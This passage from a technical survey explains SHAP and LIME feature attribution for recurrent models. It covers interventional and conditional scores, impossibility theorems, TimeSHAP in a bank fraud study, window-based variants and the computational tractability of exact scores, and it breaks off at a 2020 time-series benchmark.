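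Sundararajan and Najmi also warn that if a lender has kept a protected attribute out of a model, a conditional score for that attribute could lead an auditor to conclude that the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it gave nonzero weight to only three of ten features. The conditional version gave nonzero scores to the other seven as well. They also estimated the conditional scores directly from the training data. With that method, if a patient shares no exact feature value with any other patient, knowing any one value is enough to identify the patient, so all the features get equal scores, whatever the model computes.

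The argument for the conditional version is that the interventional version creates unrealistic inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where a splice can combine "never married" with "husband". *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) points out that such splices generally lie far from the data. Training did not constrain the model's behaviour there, so an interventional score can depend on outputs that will never occur in use. Splicing a smooth time series can produce equally odd inputs, such as a heart rate of 62 every minute except for a single reading of 140 in the middle.

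Defenders of conditional scores also don't consider credit for unused inputs a mistake, because these scores measure the information an input carries about the output, whether or not the model reads that input. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) sets out both positions and mostly adopts this one.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose, and they tested one case for each. In the first, they trained a model of loan default and reset each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they chose the features by interventional scores than by conditional ones. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score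 is exactly the change that resetting it would cause. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional scores did.

A question about what a particular trained model did with a particular input is of the loan type, so the interventional version fits it better. However, this version feeds the model unrealistic splices, which in a recurrent model also change the hidden state at every later step. Recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP default to the interventional version, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws every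 absent input separately, although it produces even more impossible combinations.

Other methods use causal relations among the inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) divides an input's effect into a direct part and a part that runs through other inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* counts only the orders of arrival that follow a known causal order. In a sequence, time provides that order. If the latch's inputs may arrive only in the order 1, 2, 3, the scores with a baseline of 0 are 1, 0 and 0, which are the amounts that each step wrote to the memory. They match because a quiet input leaves the latch's memory unchanged. In a model whose memory fades or reacts to baseline inputs, the scores would generally differ from the amounts written.

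Nearly identical features cause trouble even after one has chosen a version of SHAP. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied how feature rankings change when the same model is retrained with a different random seed. If two features are interchangeable, one trained model may rely on the first and the next on the second. They gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete in ranking every pair. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. This instability comes from real differences between the retrained models, not from an error in SHAP, but a bank that retrains every month should expect its top reason for declining payments to change occasionally just because it retrained the model.

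### KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

The number of coalitions doubles with each added input. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that computing exact scores is intractable even for logistic regression. Analysts therefore rely on approximations.

KernelSHAP is LIME's regression with different weights. Lundberg and Lee showed that the coefficients are Shapley values if there is no complexity penalty and a mask $z'$ that keeps $|z'|$ of $M$ parts has the weight

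$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full mask, which forces the formula to be exact on both. Among the other masks, the weight is largest for those that keep almost nothing or almost everything. With ten parts, a mask that keeps one has 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. LIME's kernel gives high weight only to masks close to the original input. A precursor to the SHAP paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), found that the two kernels lead to quite different credit for nonlinear effects.

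For the latch, all six partial masks have weight 1/3, and the fit gives the three inputs coefficients of 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The formula is off by 1/2 on four of those masks, such as the one that keeps only the first alarm. LIME with equal weights was off by 1/4 on every mask. KernelSHAP fits the partial masks worse because it must match the latch's output exactly on the empty and full masks.

With a realistic number of inputs, KernelSHAP samples the coalitions, so its scores vary from run to run, as LIME's do. It needs only the model's outputs, while DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP need access to the network's internals but are usually much faster.

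DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each unit of a network with its value on a reference input and passes the differences back from the output. DeepSHAP computes Shapley values for each small component, divides them by the change in that component's inputs to get multipliers, and chains the multipliers back to the input layer. The Shapley values are quick to compute when a component is linear, takes a maximum, or applies a function to one number. Chaining treats the network as linear between components, so the result is an approximation. Lundberg and Lee's list of components doesn't include the product of two changing quantities, which every gate in an LSTM computes.

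GradientSHAP draws a baseline $X$ from the data and a random fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, takes the gradient at $X + \alpha(x - X)$, and multiplies the gradient's $i$-th entry by $x_i - X_i$. The average over many draws converges to integrated gradients averaged over the baselines. For the latch with a baseline of 0, the gradient's first entry at fraction $\alpha$ is $1-\alpha$, which averages to 1/2, the first input's Shapley value. In general, integrated gradients and Shapley values differ.

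### The impossibility theorems

An analyst who sees a high score for an input usually infers something about the model, for instance that lowering the input would have lowered the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines when such inferences are sound. Its theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense, as the copied input shows, so the theorems don't cover it.

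They assume first that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baselines sometimes fall outside the neighbourhood the analyst is asking about. They also assume that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, and the assumptions do not exclude recurrent ones.

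The central result is that any score is compatible with any local behaviour. For a model with one input, where the input is 0 and the baseline is 1, completeness forces the score to be $f(0) - f(1)$. The model can rise or fall between −0.1 and 0.1 and then bend to reach any value at 1, so a score of 0.7 is possible whether the model rises or falls near 0. With many features, the proof uses a model that depends on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-input case.

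It follows that no rule for reading the scores can reliably tell two local behaviours apart. Write sensitivity for the chance of detecting a behaviour that the model has, and specificity for the chance of not reporting one that it lacks, each for the worst model in the family. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

and someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would do as well. Two consequences matter in practice. In recourse, a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome, and the scores can't settle the direction. In a search for spurious features, an auditor wants to know whether the model reacts to something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray, and the scores can't settle that either.

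Both inferences fail on the latch, though the theorem doesn't apply to it because its inputs take only two values. On $(1, 0, 1)$, each alarm scores 1/2, yet removing either one alone leaves the output at 1. On $(0, 0, 0)$ with a baseline of 0, every step scores 0, yet an alarm at any of them would light the panel.

These are worst-case results, and the scores might be more reliable for a trained network than for the worst model in its family. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for the simple family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each.

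For every network, they took 20 test cases and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. This showed whether raising the feature helped more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually responsive to it. They then checked how well each method's scores predicted these two results. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was near chance.

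The LIME in these experiments fitted a linear model to small random changes around the input. The text and image versions remove whole parts of the input instead, so this LIME's success doesn't show that one that deletes segments of a sequence would also work. The experiments also didn't include any recurrent networks.

### Replies and later work

One defence of SHAP is that it was never meant to describe local behaviour. It divides up the gap between an output and a reference, and the division is correct even when an analyst draws the wrong conclusion from it. Bilodeau and colleagues largely agree about the cause of such errors, since they blame the requirement that scores add up to a total that has little to do with the analyst's question. But the errors do occur in practice, and they cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that an eligibility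 criterion had no effect on survival.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, attribute the problem to the axioms. They prove that for a smooth model, any method that is complete, linear and gives 0 to unused features equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. With a further continuity condition, the remainder is small if the model is nearly linear over the whole range of inputs. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, whose counterexamples depend on a sharp bend in the model between the neighbourhood and the baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity, drop the other two requirements, and build scores up from very simple models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. *Prospector Heads* (2024) gives up both completeness and linearity, and cites the impossibility theorems as a reason.

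Attribution methods that give up completeness still have limits. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both point users towards a useful change and vary continuously with the input. The conflict arises near a decision boundary, where the useful direction flips. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. With such a checklist, readers of a SHAP plot would at least know which value function produced it, which published plots often leave unclear.

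Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and testing the model on it directly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a network reacts to a small change in any of ten pixels, catching over 90% of real reactions with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too steeply. A question about one event in a sequence, such as whether Monday's password change raised the score of Thursday's transfer, can take far fewer runs, because the bank needs only one extra run for each replacement it tries for the password change.

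## Applying SHAP to a recurrent model

SHAP divides credit among a list of inputs, and there is more than one reasonable way to choose that list for a recurrent model. An analyst explaining the score of a new transfer can list only the newest event's features, add the hidden state as another input, or list every event in the sequence. Bento and colleagues described these three options and chose the third for TimeSHAP, their adaptation of KernelSHAP to sequences.

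### Three lists of inputs

The options produce three different results on the alarm latch, which switches on at the first alarm and stays on. For the sequence $(1, 0, 1)$, the memory before step 3 is 1. In the table, 0 replaces anything absent, including the memory.

| What counts as an input | Change in output to explain | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 only, with the memory frozen | 0 | step 3: 0 |
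| The memory and step 3 | 1 | memory: 1/2, step 3: 1/2 |
| Every step | 1 | steps 1 to 3: 1/2, 0, 1/2 |

With the memory frozen at 1, the latch outputs 1 whether or not there is a third alarm, so the third input scores 0. This score is correct, but it measures only whether the newest input mattered given everything before it. According to Bento and colleagues, Ho and colleagues took this approach to explain a recurrent model's predictions of death in intensive care. Such scores show a doctor which of the latest readings mattered, but not whether any from the preceding hours did.

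The second option treats the whole memory as a single input, so the entire past gets one score. Either a full memory or a third alarm is enough to light the panel, so the two share the credit equally. The analyst also has to choose a baseline for the memory, which can change the scores a lot. If each step has an alarm half the time, the average memory after two steps is 3/4. Using that average as the baseline lowers both scores from 1/2 to 1/8, even though the latch never holds that value.

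Only the third option scores past events separately. It runs the model from the first step for every altered sequence, so the hidden state changes along with the inputs, but only the inputs receive scores.

### How TimeSHAP works

TimeSHAP arranges a sequence as a matrix $X$ with $d$ rows, one per feature, and $l$ columns, one per event. The baseline is a matrix $B$ of the same size, in which every column holds the average feature values in the training data.

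- For event scores, the mask has one entry per event. An absent event's whole column comes from $B$.
- For feature scores, the mask has one entry per feature. An absent feature's whole row comes from $B$, so the transaction amount, for example, becomes average in every event at once.
- For cell scores, the mask switches single entries of the matrix, such as the amount of one particular transaction.

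KernelSHAP then fits its weighted linear formula to the model's outputs on the masked sequences. The event scores and the feature scores each add up to $f(X) - f(B)$, the difference between the model's output for the real history and its output for the all-average history.

With an average-value baseline, a feature that never varies always scores 0. In Bento and colleagues' fraud study, two features scored 0 in every sequence. Each had the same value throughout the data, so replacing it with the average changed nothing. The zeros helped identify two useless columns, but they don't show how the model would react if those values changed.

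A sequence of 139 events has $2^{139}$ event coalitions, so TimeSHAP first merges old events that seem not to matter. It splits the sequence after event $i$, treats the two halves as two inputs, and computes the exact Shapley value of the older half:

$$w_{\text{old}} = \tfrac12\bigl[f(\text{old half kept}) - f(B)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(X) - f(\text{recent half kept})\bigr].$$

The search starts with only the newest event in the recent part and moves the split back one event at a time. It stops when $|w_{\text{old}}|$ falls below a tolerance $\eta$, and all events before the split become one group. Each split needs at most four runs of the model, so the number of runs grows linearly with the length of the sequence.

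The first split is equivalent to the second option. It treats the newest event as one input and all earlier events as the other, and replacing the earlier events with average ones is the same as replacing the hidden state with the one that average events produce.

Bento and colleagues justify the merging by observing that recurrent models rarely retain information from the distant past. But a small joint score doesn't guarantee small individual scores. Suppose a model's output is an account balance, and the two oldest events are a deposit of 1,000 and a withdrawal of 1,000. Their joint score is 0, so TimeSHAP can merge them, and the analyst never sees their large, opposite contributions.

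Merging can also change the scores of events outside the group. On the latch sequence $(1, 1, 1)$, each alarm scores 1/3. If the first two form a group, the group scores 1/2 and the third alarm's score rises to 1/2. TimeSHAP merges only events whose joint score is small, which probably keeps this effect small too.

Cell scores need more merging, since 60 events with 10 features make 600 cells. TimeSHAP finds the events and features whose scores exceed a threshold $\theta$ and gives each cell where they cross its own score. The remaining cells of each important event form one group, as do the remaining cells of each important feature. The pruned events form another group, and all other cells form the last. In Bento and colleagues' illustration, two events and three features pass the threshold, leaving $6 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 13$ groups instead of 600 cells. This assumes that important cells lie where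 important events and features cross, which Bento and colleagues postulate but do not prove.

TimeSHAP needs only the model's scores, but its published code also accepts hidden states, and the documentation strongly recommends supplying them to speed up the computation. The merged events are always either all real or all average, so the software presumably computes one hidden state for each case and starts every run from one of the two. It uses these hidden states only as a shortcut and doesn't score them.

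### The bank fraud study

Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP in 2021 on a Feedzai model that detects account takeovers, in which a fraudster gains access to someone else's bank account. The data contained about 20 million events. About 70% were logins, 20% transactions, and 10% "enrollments", which include changes such as a new password or device. The model turned categories into vectors, passed each event through a GRU layer, and fed the result to a small classifier. On test data, it detected 79.9% of the fraud with a false positive rate of 0.89%.

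The explanations cover only sequences that the model had flagged, so the results don't describe how it clears a customer. The pruning test used 1,000 of these sequences and sampled up to 32,000 coalitions for each, which is enough to compute exact scores for sequences of up to about 15 events.

| | No pruning | $\eta = 0.025$ | $\eta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of events to score | 138.5 | 14 | 9 |
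| Mean number of events to score | 182.1 | 32.9 | 19.7 |
| Longest sequence after pruning | 2,187 | 1,130 | 879 |
| Sequences short enough for exact scores | 10% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Relative standard deviation over 10 runs | 1.71 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

The relative standard deviation is the spread of a score between runs divided by its mean. Bento and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.025 as a compromise between stability and detail. At that setting the spread is about as large as the mean, which is a lot of noise for a method meant to guide an analyst's decision. The figure may overstate the noise in the scores that matter most, because scores with a mean close to zero inflate it. Exact scores don't vary between runs, so the noise should come from the 42% of sequences that were still too long to score exactly after pruning.

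On average, the current event accounted for 41% of the model's score and earlier events for the other 59%. The current event's average contribution was 0.28. The four events before it contributed between 0.03 and 0.13 each, with a dip to 0.06 at the event just before the current one, which was often a routine login. Contributions further back averaged around 0, although many sequences had an event with a high score between 5 and 20 steps back.

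Bento and colleagues take this long tail as evidence that the model keeps crucial information in its hidden state. They are partly right, because an earlier event can reach this model's output only through the GRU's hidden state. A nonzero score therefore means that the hidden state carried some difference forward in at least one altered sequence, but not necessarily in the real one. For example, on the latch sequence $(1, 1, 0)$, the second alarm scores 1/2, even though the memory was already full when it arrived and did not change.

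One flagged customer had 47 events and a fraud score of 0.57. The current transaction contributed 0.36 and another transaction four events earlier contributed 0.17, while the three logins between them contributed almost nothing. The current transaction's amount, which was unusually high, contributed 0.21 on its own, although it was only one of more than 2,000 cells in the input matrix. The customer's IP address also contributed strongly. It had looked ordinary in the data, but it belonged to a cloud hosting provider, which fraud experts consider suspicious.

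The second customer had 286 events and a score of 0.84. The current transaction contributed only 0.001, while the event four steps earlier contributed 0.48 and the event just before the current one contributed 0.24. The sequence contained an enrollment, then a login, then a transaction, a pattern fraud analysts know from many stolen accounts, and the location had also changed. Bento and colleagues conclude that the model had enough information to identify the account as compromised before the current transaction.

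That explanation is plausible, but effects of opposite sign can cancel in a Shapley value. A direct check would be to replace only the current transaction, keep the real history, and see whether the score stays near 0.84. This is the freezing option, which is better suited to this question than TimeSHAP.

Analysts recognised the patterns that TimeSHAP picked out. This is fairly weak evidence that the scores describe the model correctly, since any method that tended to highlight password changes and large transfers would also have seemed right to them. The result for age is more convincing. The customer's age had one of the highest average feature scores, 0.090, and the team's later audit, which used other methods, found that the model had a higher false positive rate for older customers.

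### Windows and other groups

Merging old events suits fraud detection because the decisive events tend to be recent. In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues criticise TimeSHAP for assuming that the earliest steps matter least, since an anomaly can occur anywhere in a patient's record. This criticism is slightly too strong, because TimeSHAP checks the older half's score before merging it, so an important early event is likely to stay unmerged. But it can only merge from the start of the sequence, so one important early event prevents it from merging the hundreds of unimportant ones that follow. This may be why at least one fraud sequence still had 1,130 events after pruning.

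WindowSHAP groups neighbouring steps of each variable into time windows and scores the windows. It comes in three versions:

- The stationary version cuts the record into windows of equal length.
- The sliding version scores one window against the rest of the record, moves the window along, and averages the results wherever windows overlap. This softens the arbitrary boundaries of the stationary version.
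- The dynamic version starts with the whole record as one window. It halves any window whose score exceeds a threshold and repeats this until no window does or the number of windows reaches a limit.

All three versions then spread a window's score evenly over its time steps. The dynamic version can find an important stretch anywhere in the record, but like TimeSHAP, it can miss effects that cancel out. If the first half of a window raises the predicted risk and the second half lowers it by the same amount, the window scores about 0 and the algorithm never splits it. Nayebi and colleagues count cancellation between neighbouring steps as an advantage because it removes noise, but it would also remove a real rise and fall.

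Nayebi and colleagues tested the three versions on GRU-based models for three hospital datasets, using 50 patient records or samples from each. The first model used five days of hourly records to predict six-month recovery from brain injury, the second predicted dangerous pressure inside the skull, and the third predicted death in intensive care. For each explanation, they altered the highest-scoring time points and measured how much the model's error grew.

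On the skull-pressure data, altering the points that WindowSHAP chose raised the error more than twice as much as altering those chosen by KernelSHAP or TimeSHAP. On the brain-injury records, WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP did about equally well, and both beat KernelSHAP. In one of the two tests on the intensive-care data, KernelSHAP did slightly better. The case for using windows therefore depends as much on the computation they save as on the quality of the explanations. The brain-injury model had 62 variables over 120 hours, or 7,440 cells, and KernelSHAP needed about 90 gigabytes of memory to explain one prediction. Ten-hour windows combined the cells into 744 groups and cut the processor time by 80%.

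*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* found that the number of segments matters more than the method of choosing them. An analyst with limited time should therefore probably try several window lengths before more complex ways to place the boundaries.

*ShaTS* (2025), which explains alarms in industrial systems, groups readings by sensor instead of by time. The plant in its experiments had 44 sensors and actuators, so *ShaTS* computed 44 scores however long the window was, and its running time stayed nearly constant. Scoring every reading and then adding up the scores soon exceeded the experiment's one-second limit as the window grew. An operator who needs to know which valve to inspect loses little from this grouping, but the scores no longer show when the trouble began.

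Sahatova and colleagues have a different complaint about TimeSHAP and similar methods, which is that they disregard the correlations between adjacent events.

### Later work

TimeSHAP has become a standard baseline. *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining* (2025) trains a transformer to produce Shapley values along with its predictions, and reports explanations as good as or better than TimeSHAP's on four classification datasets. On one of them, recordings of physical activities, recent time steps had the most influence, as they did in the fraud study.

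That pattern doesn't hold for every model. *TempShap* (2026) scores each cell of a forecasting model's input by its effect on the forecast's error rather than on the forecast itself. It found no consistent ordering of the scores by recency across architectures. Whether old inputs matter seems to depend on the model as well as the data, so a pruning rule that works for one network may save little time on another.

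Hospital studies have mostly used simpler adaptations. *Explainable deep-learning models to predict diaphragmatic dysfunction and cognitive stress* summed SHAP values within sliding windows to draw heat maps of how vital signs, ventilator settings and depth of sedation contributed to a patient's risk over time. WindowSHAP instead switches a whole window on or off and computes one score for it. On the latch sequence $(1, 1, 1)$, summing the scores of the first two alarms gives 2/3, while scoring them as one window gives 1/2.

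*Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* used gradient-based SHAP with 1,000 training patients as baselines. Because hospital stays vary in length, shorter records had filler steps at the end, and the study set the SHAP values of those steps to zero. This keeps meaningless steps off the chart. But if a filler step originally had a nonzero value, perhaps because the baseline patient was still in hospital at that point, the remaining values no longer add up to the difference that SHAP is supposed to explain.

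### When exact scores are feasible

All these methods approximate or regroup because exact scores seem to need a run for every coalition. For some recurrent models there is a shortcut. A weighted automaton is a model that reads symbols from a finite alphabet and has one matrix $A_\sigma$ for each symbol $\sigma$. It starts from a row vector $\alpha$, multiplies it by the matrix of each symbol in turn, and finishes with a column vector $\beta$:

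$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \alpha A_{x_1} A_{x_2} \cdots A_{x_n} \beta.$$

The running product is the hidden state, and $\beta$ is the readout. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, note that weighted automata are equivalent to a class of linear recurrent networks. The latch is one too. Let its state be the row vector $(h, 1)$, with $\alpha = (0, 1)$ and $\beta = (1, 0)^\top$. A quiet input leaves the state alone, so $A_0$ is the identity matrix, and an alarm sets $h$ to 1:

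$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (h, 1)\,A_1 = (1, 1).$$

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that baseline and interventional SHAP take polynomial time for weighted automata, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For interventional SHAP, the inputs may come from a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved condition, such as "stable" or "deteriorating", changes at random from step to step and affects what the monitor records.

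With independent inputs, a short recursion shows why this is possible. Let $u_k(t)$ be the sum of the hidden states after step $t$ over all coalitions that keep exactly $k$ of the first $t$ inputs. Then

$$u_k(t) = u_{k-1}(t-1)\,A_{x_t} + u_k(t-1)\,\bar A_t,$$

where $\bar A_t$ is the average matrix over the values that input $t$ can take, or the baseline value's matrix for baseline SHAP. The first term covers the coalitions that keep input $t$ and the second covers those that replace it. To score input $i$, one runs the recursion once with $i$ always kept and once with $i$ always replaced, applies $\beta$, and weights the difference at each coalition size by the Shapley formula. For 139 events, this takes tens of thousands of small matrix products per score instead of $2^{139}$ runs.

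The recursion works because the update is linear in the state, so updating a sum of hidden states gives the same result as updating each one and then adding the results. A nonlinear update breaks this equality, and the recursion can no longer process the coalitions' hidden states as a single sum.

Conditional SHAP is harder to compute than interventional SHAP. Marzouk and de la Higuera showed that it takes polynomial time for weighted automata when each input depends only on the one before. It becomes intractable when the inputs follow a hidden Markov model, although interventional SHAP remains tractable for the same automaton.

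*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) strengthens the result for linear recurrent networks. Interventional SHAP takes polynomial time and also parallelises well, because separate processors can combine neighbouring steps, much as linear recurrent models do when they process a sequence. The number of processors in the proof grows with the fifth power of the sequence length, which is about 50 billion for 139 events before counting the size of the model. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in principle, and the algorithm cannot be expected to run as written. The theorem also does not cover a whole language model built from linear recurrent layers, because such models have nonlinear functions between the layers.

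For recurrent networks with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* proves that exact interventional SHAP is intractable even when the inputs are independent. This result rests on the usual assumption that certain problems long believed to be hard really are hard. The proof uses the fact that SHAP scores add up to the output minus the average output. If a network outputs only 0 or 1, we can therefore use the scores to work out its average output, and from that whether any sequence makes it output 1. That is hard to determine because a small ReLU network can check whether a string differs from each string on a list in at most $k$ places, and finding out whether such a string exists is a known hard problem.

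Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that, for any model with independent inputs, computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output.

A fixed baseline removes the averaging, but SHAP scores are still hard to compute. A ReLU network can add up votes and compare the total with a quota, and determining whether a particular voter can ever change the result is hard. The voter's SHAP score is above 0 exactly when that voter can change the result, so even deciding whether an event's score is zero is intractable in general.

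These are worst-case results about exact scores. A particular trained network may be easier to analyse, and sampling still gives estimates. But the results make a fast exact method for all nonlinear recurrent networks unlikely, so the noise in the fraud study isn't a temporary software defect.

### Equal scores, different memories

Even exact scores for every sequence would not determine what a model stores. Compare the latch with a register that has three memory slots, all starting at 0. At each step, the register shifts its contents by one slot, drops the last value, and puts the new input in the first slot. It outputs 1 if any slot contains a 1. After three steps, it holds all three inputs.

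| | Latch | Register |
|---|---|---|
| Memory after $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 | $(1, 0, 1)$ |
| Memory after $(1, 0, 0)$ | 1 | $(0, 0, 1)$ |
| Change in memory at step 3 of $(1, 0, 1)$ | none | $(0, 1, 0)$ becomes $(1, 0, 1)$ |
| Output after $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP scores for $(1, 0, 1)$, baseline 0 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |

The two models give the same output on all eight sequences of three inputs. Baseline, interventional and conditional SHAP all use the model only through its outputs, so every coalition has the same value in both models and every score agrees. This holds for any baseline and any number of explained sequences. LIME also gives both models the same explanation if it uses the same masks. Yet the register stores how many alarms there were and when they came, while the latch stores neither.

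The other two options also give both models the same scores. If the memory is frozen before step 3, both models output 1 with or without the third alarm, so the third input scores 0 in both. If the memory is treated as a single input with the all-quiet memory as its baseline, the memory and the third input score 1/2 each in both models. This option does change the hidden state, but only by replacing all of it at once, and the two models' memories have the same effect on the output when replaced whole.

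The register and the latch give different outputs on some longer sequences, because the register loses an alarm after three more steps and the latch never does. But if the latch is modified to store a second number that counts the alarms, and the readout doesn't use that number, its outputs match the plain latch's on sequences of every length. Their SHAP scores therefore always match too, even though only the modified latch stores how many alarms there have been.

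A bank might want to know whether its fraud model still stores how many times a customer has changed their password, perhaps because the customer has asked for that information to be deleted. If the readout doesn't use the count, SHAP gives the same scores whether or not the model stores it.

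## How removing parts of a sequence misleads

SHAP and LIME compute their scores from how the model behaves on altered sequences. In a recurrent model, a small alteration can have large side effects, so the scores can mislead even about which past inputs changed the output, let alone what the memory held.

### Sequences that could not occur

A heart monitor might store the last reading and the largest change so far between consecutive readings, and output that largest change. For the readings 72, 73 and 74, the output is 1. If an analyst removes the middle reading by setting it to 0, the monitor receives 72, 0 and 74, and the output rises to 74. The middle reading then appears to have lowered the output by 73, even though it was typical of the record.

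The monitor computes correctly in both runs. But no patient's heart rate goes from 72 to 0 to 74 in three minutes, so the second run doesn't show how the monitor uses normal readings. A trained network is even less predictable when an input is off-distribution, meaning unlike its training data. García-García and colleagues raise the same objection to adding random noise to an economic series, as LIME often does, because the noisy values can contradict the ones before them.

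Replacing removed values with averages is less extreme than replacing them with zeros, but it can also create impossible inputs. If a model codes event types as zeros and ones, the average event might be 70% login, 20% transaction and 10% password change. Conditional SHAP avoids such inputs, but it can give credit to inputs that the model ignores. Explanations that use unrealistic inputs can also be manipulated, so a reassuring explanation doesn't prove that a model is sound.

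### One removed step, many changed states

Replacing one input of a recurrent model can change the hidden state at that step and at every later one. Suppose a single button switches an infusion pump between on and off, and a model's memory tracks whether the pump is on. In a 100-step sequence, a nurse presses the button at steps 1 and 50, so the pump runs from step 1 through step 49 and is off from step 50 on.

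Without the first press, the pump is off through step 49. The second press, which turned the pump off in the real record, now turns it on, and it runs from step 50 to the end. Replacing one input has changed all 100 states.

SHAP averages over both situations. With "no press" as the baseline, each press turns the pump on if it is added first and off if it is added second, so both presses score 0. Yet removing either one alone would leave the pump running at the end.

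Many trained networks forget, which limits the damage. If a memory keeps 90% of its contents at each step, a disturbance halves about every seven steps. But a memory that can hold a fact for 100 steps can hold the effect of a bad replacement just as long, so the models with the best memories are the most exposed to this problem. Their hidden states can also reach combinations of values that never arose in training, even if each replacement looks plausible by itself.

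### Credit split among similar steps

Suppose two sensors feed the alarm latch, and one sounds 29 times in a row while the other sounds once. Any one of the 30 alarms would light the panel on its own, so SHAP with a baseline of 0 gives each a score of 1/30. Scores that small can disappear in sampling noise, and the panel stays lit if any single alarm is deleted.

Adding up the scores by sensor gives 29/30 for the first and 1/30 for the second. If each sensor is treated as one input before scoring, both score 1/2. The first sensor's apparent dominance comes entirely from how often it reported. Unlike the dilution in conditional SHAP, this split also occurs with a fixed baseline and among inputs that the model reads.

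García-García and colleagues describe the same fragmentation in economic forecasting, where a year of monthly interest rates enters a model as 12 separate inputs. One remedy they discuss, Vector SHAP, removes a variable's whole history at once. This shows how much interest rates mattered overall, but not which month's rate mattered.

### A new output at every step

Many monitoring models produce an output after every step, and each output has its own explanation. On the sequence $(1, 0, 1)$, the latch's SHAP scores with a baseline of 0 are as follows.

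| Output explained | Value | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| After step 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

When the third input arrives, neither the output nor the memory changes, but the first alarm's score halves. Both rows are correct, because the first alarm now shares the credit with a second alarm that is also sufficient on its own. Someone watching the scores would still reasonably suppose that something had changed inside the model.

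Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) object in *Delta-XAI* that most methods explain each time step independently. They adapted 14 existing methods to explain the difference between predictions instead. *DeltaSHAP* (2025) applies Shapley values to the change between consecutive predictions about a patient. Explaining the change is often closer to what an operator needs. Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* that an anomaly probability of 0.80 can mean that a server is failing, stable or recovering.

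Still, explaining the change doesn't remove the oddity in the latch. The output doesn't change between steps 2 and 3, but because SHAP is linear, standard SHAP applied to this change gives −1/2 to the first alarm and +1/2 to the third. There is also little evidence yet that methods designed for changes are more accurate. Rajkumar and colleagues compared five methods on 50 changes in a temperature model's score but did not show that the method from *Delta-XAI* was the best.

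### The 2020 benchmark

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built data in which they knew where the signal was, so that they could measure how often explanations of sequences go wrong. Each sequence was a grid of 50 features by 50 steps, filled with one of seven kinds of background, such as random noise or a noisy wave. In most layouts, they then added a constant to certain cells for one class and subtracted it for the other.

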